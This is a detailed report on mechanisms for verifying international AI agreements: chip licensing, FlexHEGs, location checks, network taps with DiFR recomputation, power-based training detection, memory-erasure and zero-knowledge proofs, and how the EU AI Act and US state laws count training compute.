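The owner can carry the licence to the chip as a file, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. In a scheme from RAND that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand unlicensed chips would do the work of a hundred licensed ones, and a 90-day training run would take almost 25 years. Intel has used a similar method to sell access to extra processor features.

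An allowance could in principle enforce a cap on training. Each of the ten thousand chips in the earlier 90-day example performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. An allowance of 10²¹ FLOP per chip would limit them to 10²⁵ FLOP in total. But a simple counter cannot distinguish training from answering customers' questions, so both would use up the allowance. The authority would have to either restrict lawful services or grant enough computation for a forbidden run. Licensing is therefore better at controlling who can use chips than what they use them for.

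The count also has to be reliable. The H100 has performance counters that could be adapted at low cost, but Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them through the firmware. Petrie has proposed thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each of which checks licences and can shut down an essential piece of logic. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. Even five times as many would be only 2.5% of the chip's transistors, so the effort of designing and testing the blocks may matter more than the space they take up.

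Another type of limit applies to the connections between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a workshop report, discusses encrypted connections that could show which chips belong to a cluster and restrict how many can join it. Such a limit works only while large training runs need fast connections. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, according to research cited by Ansari.

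### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A fixed licensing circuit can enforce only the rule built into it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would place a programmable *guarantee processor* next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record or block them according to whatever rules the parties had agreed on. If sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

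The guarantee processor could count FLOP, record hashes of training data and check the conditions under which a model runs. By accounting for all the chip's work, it could also support negative claims, such as that the chip was not used for a particular kind of training. This would be an advantage over simple licensing, which cannot distinguish between uses. The parties could change the rules when training methods changed, without replacing the hardware.

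Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but say that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They expect reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years. The guarantee processor would also have to handle everything an AI chip sends or receives, and it is not known how much this would reduce speed. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but an attacker who got through it would defeat the whole mechanism.

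### Resistance to different adversaries

How secure these mechanisms need to be depends on what the owner would lose by being caught. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish minimal, covert and overt adversaries. A minimal adversary has little reason to cheat or is unwilling to do much to get away with it. A covert adversary will cheat if it expects to escape detection. An overt adversary does not mind being caught. The table applies these classes to the mechanisms above, assuming engineers have finished building them.

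| Mechanism | Minimal adversary | Covert adversary | Overt adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and confidential computing | Effective | Effective against altered software; physical attacks remain a risk unless inspectors can examine chips | Of little use, because the owner can refuse to report |
| Location verification | Effective | Effective if a missing reply leads to an investigation | Shows at most that a chip has stopped replying |
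| Offline licensing | Effective | Effective if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find | Can still restrict the chip, but only if the owner cannot defeat its physical protection |
| FlexHEG | Effective | As for licensing, with more detailed rules | As for licensing |

Two states that wanted to preserve an agreement would probably be covert adversaries, since either would lose the other's cooperation if caught cheating. A smuggler in a country that protects smuggling is closer to an overt adversary. The same chip may therefore be secure enough to verify a treaty but not to enforce export controls.

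Against a covert adversary, inspectors only need tampering to leave traces, and they don't have to examine every chip. Suppose a state has altered 1,000 of its 10,000 chips. Inspectors who examine 30 at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If the state has altered only 100 chips, the inspectors need to examine about 300 for a similar chance of finding one. These figures assume that an examination always reveals tampering, which still needs to be proven.

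Ansari classifies adversaries by resources instead, as commercial actors, well-resourced non-state groups and states. States can use specialised laboratories to modify individual chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to modify thousands this way. Whether it is depends on how long each chip takes. If one workbench could alter a chip a day, a hundred could alter 10,000 in 100 days, which a determined state might be able to afford. Each chip needs its own key, because a shared key would let an attacker who had opened one chip impersonate all the others. Ansari considers the more serious threat from states to be a flaw introduced at the factory, which could affect a whole production run.

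### Readiness and lead times

Ansari rates the 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable today to speculative. Some appear more than once because a simple version is further along than a secure one. The summary of the ratings lists eight with a version that is deployable today:

- cloud providers' records
- software that recognises AI training from its use of power, networks and chips
- power monitoring
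- trade data
- physical inspection
- cloud providers' control over access
- export controls
- reporting rules for large training runs

Software-based location checks and attestation on existing commercial chips are rated near-term. FLOP metering, FlexHEGs, hardware off-switches and attestation secure enough for a treaty are rated as requiring research and development, which means they are plausible but have no working prototype. A mechanism that requires several governments to approve a training run cryptographically is rated speculative.

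The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chip companies may be further ahead in private. Still, the ratings support the premise that the tools are not ready, at least for the most demanding uses. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception, because it suits a treaty well and is ready to deploy.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough in data centres would take another 4 years. Work that began in April 2026, when the taxonomy appeared, would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034. New training methods and the spread of chip manufacturing make such mechanisms hard to impose by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic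 one.

Part of the delay comes from chips already in use. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the mechanism, chips without it would make up about 6% of the total after four years. But at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate could still perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days if someone could combine them all, 200 times the EU's threshold. New chip features cannot cover older chips, but mechanisms that need only a software update can reach at least some of them, and much sooner.

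### Deployment and legislation

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, generally available since May 2026, can report where the company's chips are. A program on the customer's servers sends measurements of the chips' condition and use to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia (2026) published the program's code so that customers could audit it. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said that the location feature estimates a chip's position from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers and relies on the chips' confidential-computing functions.

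Nvidia's monitoring software was optional for customers at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it unlikely to stop smuggling, and that it could not disable a chip. In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia said that it would also require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits.

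Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 chips by then, compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. The units differ slightly, but coverage is clearly small relative to the estimated smuggling. Coverage also begins with customers who want to stay on good terms with Nvidia, who may therefore be the least likely to smuggle. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that signed attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. Nvidia had not announced when the requirement would start or exactly how audits would verify location.

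The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, but this year's was not yet law.

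The Act may do less for chip technology than its name suggests. The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners who can predict an audit could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound unless Commerce insists on short notice. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, an earlier version ruled out any reading that would require a kill switch or a location-based lock. Offline licensing would need separate legislation.

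Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. Foster also told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the Act's anti-smuggling requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). An industry association that includes Nvidia had called those requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed Foster's account, but its software is good evidence that basic location checks are practical.

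Companies can also give assurances by contract. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The two companies backed the deal with a binding agreement on security and responsible use, and gave assurances to the US and Emirati governments. A contract can cover things that a location check cannot, such as who may rent the chips. Contracts work best against a minimal or covert adversary, because such an adversary could lose future supplies.

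### Unfinished engineering and unsolved research

Most of the remaining work on location verification is engineering and administration. Someone has to choose sites for the landmark servers, keep a registry of chips and decide what happens when a chip stops replying. Licence checks that build on existing secure boot and attestation records that cover a whole cluster also look like engineering problems. More staff should speed up this work, particularly inside chip companies, which control the firmware.

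Protecting AI chips from physical tampering by a state is a research problem. O'Gara and colleagues list tamper resistance against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges, along with protecting owners' secrets and supporting many different chip and network designs. Nobody has shown that an enclosure suitable for a top AI chip can keep out a state laboratory for years. Rival states also lack an agreed way to confirm that a finished chip, with its billions of transistors, matches its published design. More money would allow more attempts at both problems but may not solve either.

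FlexHEGs and Petrie's security blocks could belong to either category. According to Ansari, nobody has manufactured either design or tested it against physical attacks. Building a prototype and paying a skilled team to try to break it would show how much of the remaining work is engineering. The result would be useful to funders even if the team broke it.

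## Checking a data centre from outside the chips

Verifiers could check a data centre without relying on secure AI chips by assuming that any chip in it may be helping the prover cheat. They would monitor the cables that carry data in and out and the power the chips draw, and rerun a sample of the work on machines they trust.

### Why rivals may trust neither side's chips

Even a chip whose layout matches its published design could contain a hidden flaw. Cankaya's system overview cites researchers who built a malicious change into a chip by altering only the chemical impurities in its transistors. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. In nuclear arms control, researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

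Cankaya therefore recommends giving low priority to processors that two rivals could both trust. In the overview's design, each state relies on its own processors, and these check one another's results. The only parts both states must trust are simple optical components that cannot compute. A fibre splitter, for example, joins two strands of glass so that light entering one leaves through both. Inspectors from either side can examine it under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

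External devices can also cover chips that are already in use. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of AI hardware, these limits would be $1 billion and $100 million.

Checking a data centre from outside the chips requires tight physical security. The parties would have to monitor the perimeter, the cabling, everyone who enters and any suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. Guards and cameras are familiar, but a state would have to let a rival's equipment and inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.

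### One check from start to finish

Suppose the prover declares that a cluster only answers customers' questions, using a model that the agreement permits. In Cankaya's design, a check on one answer would go as follows:

1. The customer's question enters the data centre through a fibre cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap on the cable divides all the data passing in both directions into pieces and computes a hash of each piece.
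2. The tap sends the verifier the hashes and nothing else. A splitter gives the prover a copy of this message, so the prover can confirm that no secrets went with it.
3. The prover stores the data and records which hashes belong to which answer, along with the model, software and settings that produced it.
4. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random.
5. The prover feeds the matching data into a small, sealed cluster inside the data centre, which hashes it again. If the prover has changed anything, the new hashes will differ from the verifier's.
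6. The sealed cluster runs the declared model on the question again and compares the result with the stored answer.
7. Only "match" or "no match" leaves the building.

There is no practical way to find different data with the same hash, so the prover cannot rewrite its records once the verifier has the hashes. The verifier can also reanalyse old records when better software becomes available, as long as the prover still has the data.

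The sealed cluster handles the prover's secrets, so both sides need to trust its verdict. Cankaya proposes at least three separate sets of machines from different suppliers: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and the cluster releases a verdict only if they agree. To rerun a large model quickly, each party could use ordinary AI chips that it does not trust. A simple, secure processor would give these chips the question but withhold the prover's answer and compare the two answers itself, so a compromised chip could not fake a match.

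Nuclear researchers have designed similar systems. One called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

A "no match" result could mean that the prover lied, but a software bug or a hardware fault could also cause it. If the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, and if it accepted every excuse, the checks would deter nobody. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches. Missing data is easier to judge, because a prover that cannot produce what it promised to keep has failed the check.

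### How many items to check

The sealed cluster can be small because the verifier needs only a sample, as with inspections for altered chips. Let f be the share of items that the prover has misreported. A randomly chosen item is honest with probability 1 − f, and n such items are all honest with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one misreported item is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

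With f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 95%. The table gives other values from Cankaya's overview.

| Items checked | Chance of detection if 1% are misreported | Chance of detection if 0.1% are misreported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of items. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 300 of those requests, or one in 57 million, would still probably expose a prover that misreported 1% of the total.

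The formula depends on several assumptions:

- *The choice is random and comes after the prover has committed to its records.* A prover that could predict the sample would keep those items honest.
- *A check always exposes a misreported item.* If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would detect a 1% violation with a probability of 78% instead of 95%.
- *The records cover all the work.* The verifier cannot draw an item that nobody recorded, so sampling alone cannot find undeclared compute.
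- *The violation involves many items.* One request in a million would be 17,000 a day in Cankaya's example. With 3,000 checks a day, the verifier would have a 0.3% chance of catching this on any one day and about a 67% chance over a year.
- *Honest items pass.* If one honest item in a thousand failed by accident, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, and 3,000 checks would do so 95% of the time.

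The last assumption is a problem for AI, because an honest prover's answer may differ from the one the sealed cluster produces.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

The differences come from rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the chip processes together.

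A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In one experiment, a model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it was set to always pick the most likely token, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

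DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", avoids the problem by comparing tokens one at a time. Models usually pick among likely tokens with the help of random numbers, so the prover and verifier first agree on the seed that generates them. The verifier then feeds the question and the prover's entire answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the trusted copy works out which token it would have picked after the same preceding text. The score for that position is

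score = z(trusted copy's token) − z(prover's token)

where z is the trusted copy's rating of a token plus noise from the shared random numbers. The score is zero if the tokens are the same and small if they were nearly tied. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold by running models honestly on different chips and software and measuring how much the scores varied. They tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest prover and the verifier.

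The researchers then simulated provers that secretly compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, which could free up chips for undeclared work. Within 300 tokens, DiFR distinguished the compressed models from the original with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A second version, which compares compact summaries of the model's internal calculations, needed only two tokens. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory, typically took the basic method 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

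Allowing more kinds of hardware makes the test less sensitive. For the 30-billion-parameter model, Karvonen and colleagues' basic score could reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model picked its tokens when both sides used the same hardware and software, but not when the test allowed several types of chip. They did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up models.

Any tolerance also lets a dishonest prover hide data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check, designed to stop attackers from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. Based on its results, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens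 per second, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the prover runs every chip at full capacity and controls all the answers.

An exact match would leave no such room. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that ordinary AI software repeats its outputs exactly if the type of chip, software, weights, batch size and division of work between chips stay the same. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the prover would need to record one extra number each time the model runs. Cankaya found true randomness only in certain compressed-model routines, which add numbers in whatever order the parallel calculations finish. Provers could agree to avoid these routines.

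The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of several types of Nvidia chip bit for bit. Cankaya mostly tested it on separate parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, but also checked a complete pass through the model. The emulator is a proof of concept and still needs to be faster. These results make non-determinism look more like an engineering problem than a fundamental limit, at least for inference. Neither DiFR nor the emulator has shown that a verifier can rerun part of a large training run with the same precision.

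### Network taps and other ways out

Recomputation can explain the contents of the data that leaves a building, but a prover could also send information out in other ways, such as by encoding it in the timing of its messages. The tap design that Cankaya and colleagues first published in April 2026 therefore includes a "Secure Gateway Device" that computes hashes, releases data on a fixed schedule, and overwrites the parts of each message that the sender could otherwise choose freely.

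Some of the replacement values must be random to keep the network secure, and whoever chose them could hide a message in them. The prover and verifier therefore generate them together. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them. Neither side can control the result, and both can use fibre splitters to check that the device used that result.

The gateway is on the link between the data centre and the outside world, so it cannot stop secret work inside. It is meant to stop the results from getting out. This is a strong defence if the result is a trained model, which may take up a terabyte. Cankaya and colleagues consider it futile to try to block every bit, so the defence is weaker if the result is a short answer to an important question. The design also does not limit hidden messages coming in, and it fails if the building has any unmonitored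 link.

Taps on the cables between AI chips would give more direct evidence of what the chips are computing. For inference, Cankaya suggests treating a few hundred chips as a sealed unit and monitoring only the traffic crossing its boundary. A large training run uses many more chips, which constantly exchange data, so the verifier would need either a much larger sealed unit, perhaps the entire cluster, or taps that can keep up with the far faster internal connections. Baker and colleagues add that the strongest taps would require new hardware next to the chips, which would lose some of the advantage of a retrofit. They also list analysing this internal traffic as an open problem.

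### Power and other analog sensors

A chip's power use reveals something about its work without exposing the data. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that these synchronised changes made power use jump by tens of megawatts when Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model. Inference lacks this shared rhythm because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

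Experiments on single chips have been encouraging. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 non-AI tasks for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Some of the four disguises they tried for training weakened detection, though an extra rule raised it to at least 98% for the hardest one. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

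Chips have built-in sensors too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia chip, a wider range of hardware than the probe experiments covered. But a prover who controls the chip's software could falsify the readings, so using this method to check a rival state would require secure chips, which external devices are meant to make unnecessary.

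A verifier may be able to detect forbidden work by knowing only what permitted work looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor to recognise only the permitted work on an H200 and flag anything else. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

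Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before investigating. The monitor also depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. Leaving out one type of permitted work usually caused constant alarms, which a verifier would notice, but if the recording included training, the monitor could miss later training without any warning. Inspectors would therefore need to control the recording closely and test the monitor regularly with known examples of training.

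Putting a probe on every chip would also be intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter for an entire facility, simulating the facility's power use because they had no measurements from a real one. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. That would be about three false alarms a day, so a verifier would do better to judge a whole day's readings together.

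Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight disguises. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, this disguise increased the compute a model needed to learn as much by 93% to 267%. If the same were true of large models, a 90-day run would take between 174 and 330 days on the same chips. Even an imperfect meter could slow down a cheat and give the verifier more time to find other evidence.

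Power readings cannot show which model a chip is running or whether a particular training run is allowed. Other machines whose power draw has a similar rhythm can also set off a facility meter. But coarse measurements are less likely to leak commercial secrets, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out. Fast probes carry more risk, since researchers have recovered parts of AI models from physical signals of this kind. A slow meter on the whole building may be easier for states to accept, but it is the option that still needs testing on real hardware.

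### Proofs that memory is empty

A prover might keep a forbidden model, or the saved progress of a secret training run, in its servers' memory. A proof of erasure would force it to delete this data. The verifier sends the server enough random data to fill all its memory, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a short deadline for each reply. Random data cannot be compressed, so a server that kept anything else would not have room for all the random data.

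The sampling formula applies here too. If the prover held back 1% of the memory, 300 questions would expose it about 95% of the time, as long as the server could not fetch the missing data from elsewhere before the deadline. Reading from local memory takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching from another server takes about 1 to 2 microseconds. In principle a precise timer could detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a data-centre network. The parties could instead disconnect each server during the test.

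Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours, so frequent tests would interrupt the prover's business. Each test would also show only that the memory was clear at that moment, not what the chips had done earlier. Frequent tests could still make a long secret training run difficult, because the prover would have to move its saved progress elsewhere before every test.

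Researchers differ on how central these proofs should be. Cankaya treats them as an optional addition to network taps. At the AViD workshop, Baker outlined a proposal to avoid retrofitted hardware by making memory tests the foundation for proving what happens in a data centre. Amodo has begun early-stage experiments with memory wiping.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* is mathematical evidence that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. A prover could use one to show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without giving the verifier's machines access to the model or the customer's data. The parties could then do without the sealed cluster, which is difficult to secure.

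The obstacle is how long proofs take to generate. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass needs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP, which takes about a third of a second if the chip sustains half its peak speed, so the proof took over 2,000 times as long as the pass. A 2025 system, ZKTorch, took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

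Estimates of how long proofs take vary enormously. Karvonen and colleagues cite a calculation that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if every token needed a separate proof. Cankaya assumes that one proof can cover the whole answer, so one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya's assumption seems better for an audit, because the answer already exists and the model can process all its tokens in one pass.

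Sampling makes the amount of computation much more manageable. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips, setting aside 100 would yield about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the answers broke the rules. If the computation per proof kept growing with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests, a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, or 0.5% of the fleet. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a 13-billion-parameter model.

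*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that researchers have narrowed the speed gap over the past two years, and that real-time proofs for leading models are becoming plausible in the coming years. Rounding is still a difficulty because zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of AI chips. The verifier would have to accept a tolerance or include an emulation of the chip's rounding in the proof, and Cankaya describes the second option as an open problem.

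### Designs and prototypes in 2026

The most complete plan is Cankaya's June 2026 system overview, published through MIRI. It shows how taps, recomputation and physical security could fit together, but it is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it. It leaves open how to install and power the taps securely, and how to raise an alarm that a state could not suppress. The sealed cluster is especially hard to secure. A small leak to the prover's side may be tolerable, but the verifier's machines in that cluster handle the prover's models and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter.

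The Secure Gateway Device is also a design. Cankaya and colleagues tested part of it in a software simulation that processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. They expect specialised hardware to close this gap, and other researchers have built devices that clean up network traffic at 100 gigabits per second. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If that is right, a modest grant could establish whether the basic device works, although making it secure against a rival state would take much more testing.

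Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot should show whether taps can capture the information needed for recomputation without disrupting normal work. Amodo also hosted the H200 that Gargiulo and Kulp used for their power measurements, so one small company is contributing to several parts of the field.

Lucid Computing is running a testbed on racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to break the mechanisms, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones. This independence is valuable because the people who designed the methods ran most of the other experiments. A flaw found on the testbed would also be easier to repair than one exploited under a working treaty, since a state could practise the attack in secret on a copy of the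 equipment before using it on a real data centre. Amodo's account of the two projects, written after late July 2026, describes work in progress and gives no results.

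## Checking compliance with a limit on training

To check a limit on training, the parties need an agreed way of counting computation, a record of the whole training run, and some assurance that no part of it took place on hidden chips. A verifier cannot tell how much computation went into a particular model just by rerunning a sample of answers or reading a building's power meter.

### Limits in current law

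The European Union and two US states impose duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute, but none of them prohibits training above that amount.

The EU AI Act requires a company whose general-purpose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, unless regulators accept that it poses no systemic risk. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will do so, which can be before training starts.

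California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Developers above it must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it was due to take effect in January 2027.

Under all three laws, the developer does the counting. A treaty between rivals could not rely on that.

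### Two ways to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One starts from the model. For every token of training text, each of the model's parameters, or weights, takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to correct it. For a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters on every token,

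training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ FLOP. Text counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts as about 10 trillion tokens. Many recent models are not dense, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token. If a model uses only an eighth of them, putting the full number into the formula overstates its compute about eightfold.

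The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their sustained speed and the running time. The guidelines define sustained speed as peak speed × *utilisation*, the share of that peak the chips reach. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. They take 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 29 days to reach 10²⁵.

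A verifier can check the two counts against each other. Suppose the prover declares the 400-billion-parameter model but only 21 trillion tokens, which comes to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the verifier knows that the 10,000 chips were busy for all 289 days. Either the chips ran at 20% of peak speed, or half their work is missing from the declaration. The prover can easily lie about utilisation, because slow connections and breakdowns can lower it on an honest run too. The verifier would need separate evidence of utilisation, such as power readings or recomputation.

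The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold without knowing it. Such an error is tolerable when the consequence is a late notification, but rivals who might leave a treaty over a breach would want a buffer below the limit.

The guidelines also count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. AI chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and on Nvidia's Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, as Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about compute limits. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach the limit in half the time or less on the same chips. A treaty would have to specify whether operations at different precisions should count equally.

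### Hard cases

Modern training is rarely one pass over a fixed body of text. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The table shows how this rule applies to five cases.

| Case | Counts towards the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Updates to the model and, on the most natural reading, the attempts it generates | Training a separate model to score the attempts |
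| Synthetic data | Generating data that the developer keeps private, including samples it discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible; failed experiments |
| Distillation | Training the smaller model, and generating private data for it | Training the larger "parent" model |
| Building on earlier models | Training any earlier weights that the developer starts from or merges | Exploratory research that only taught the staff something |
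| Several sites | Work at every site | Nothing is exempt because of its location |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The Commission's annex on counting compute has no separate rule for these attempts. But if a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, and it would be odd to treat attempts at a task differently. California's definition explicitly mentions reinforcement learning.

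Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If a developer trains on one attempt in ten, it uses 20 operations on generation for every six on training. Counting only the updates would capture 23% of the total, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would appear as 2.3 × 10²⁵. Generation also resembles serving customers, so a prover could declare it as that, and a power sensor that detects training might miss it.

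Public synthetic data is exempt because developers often cannot tell it from other text on the internet. The exemption also lets a company lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, although competitors could then use the data too.

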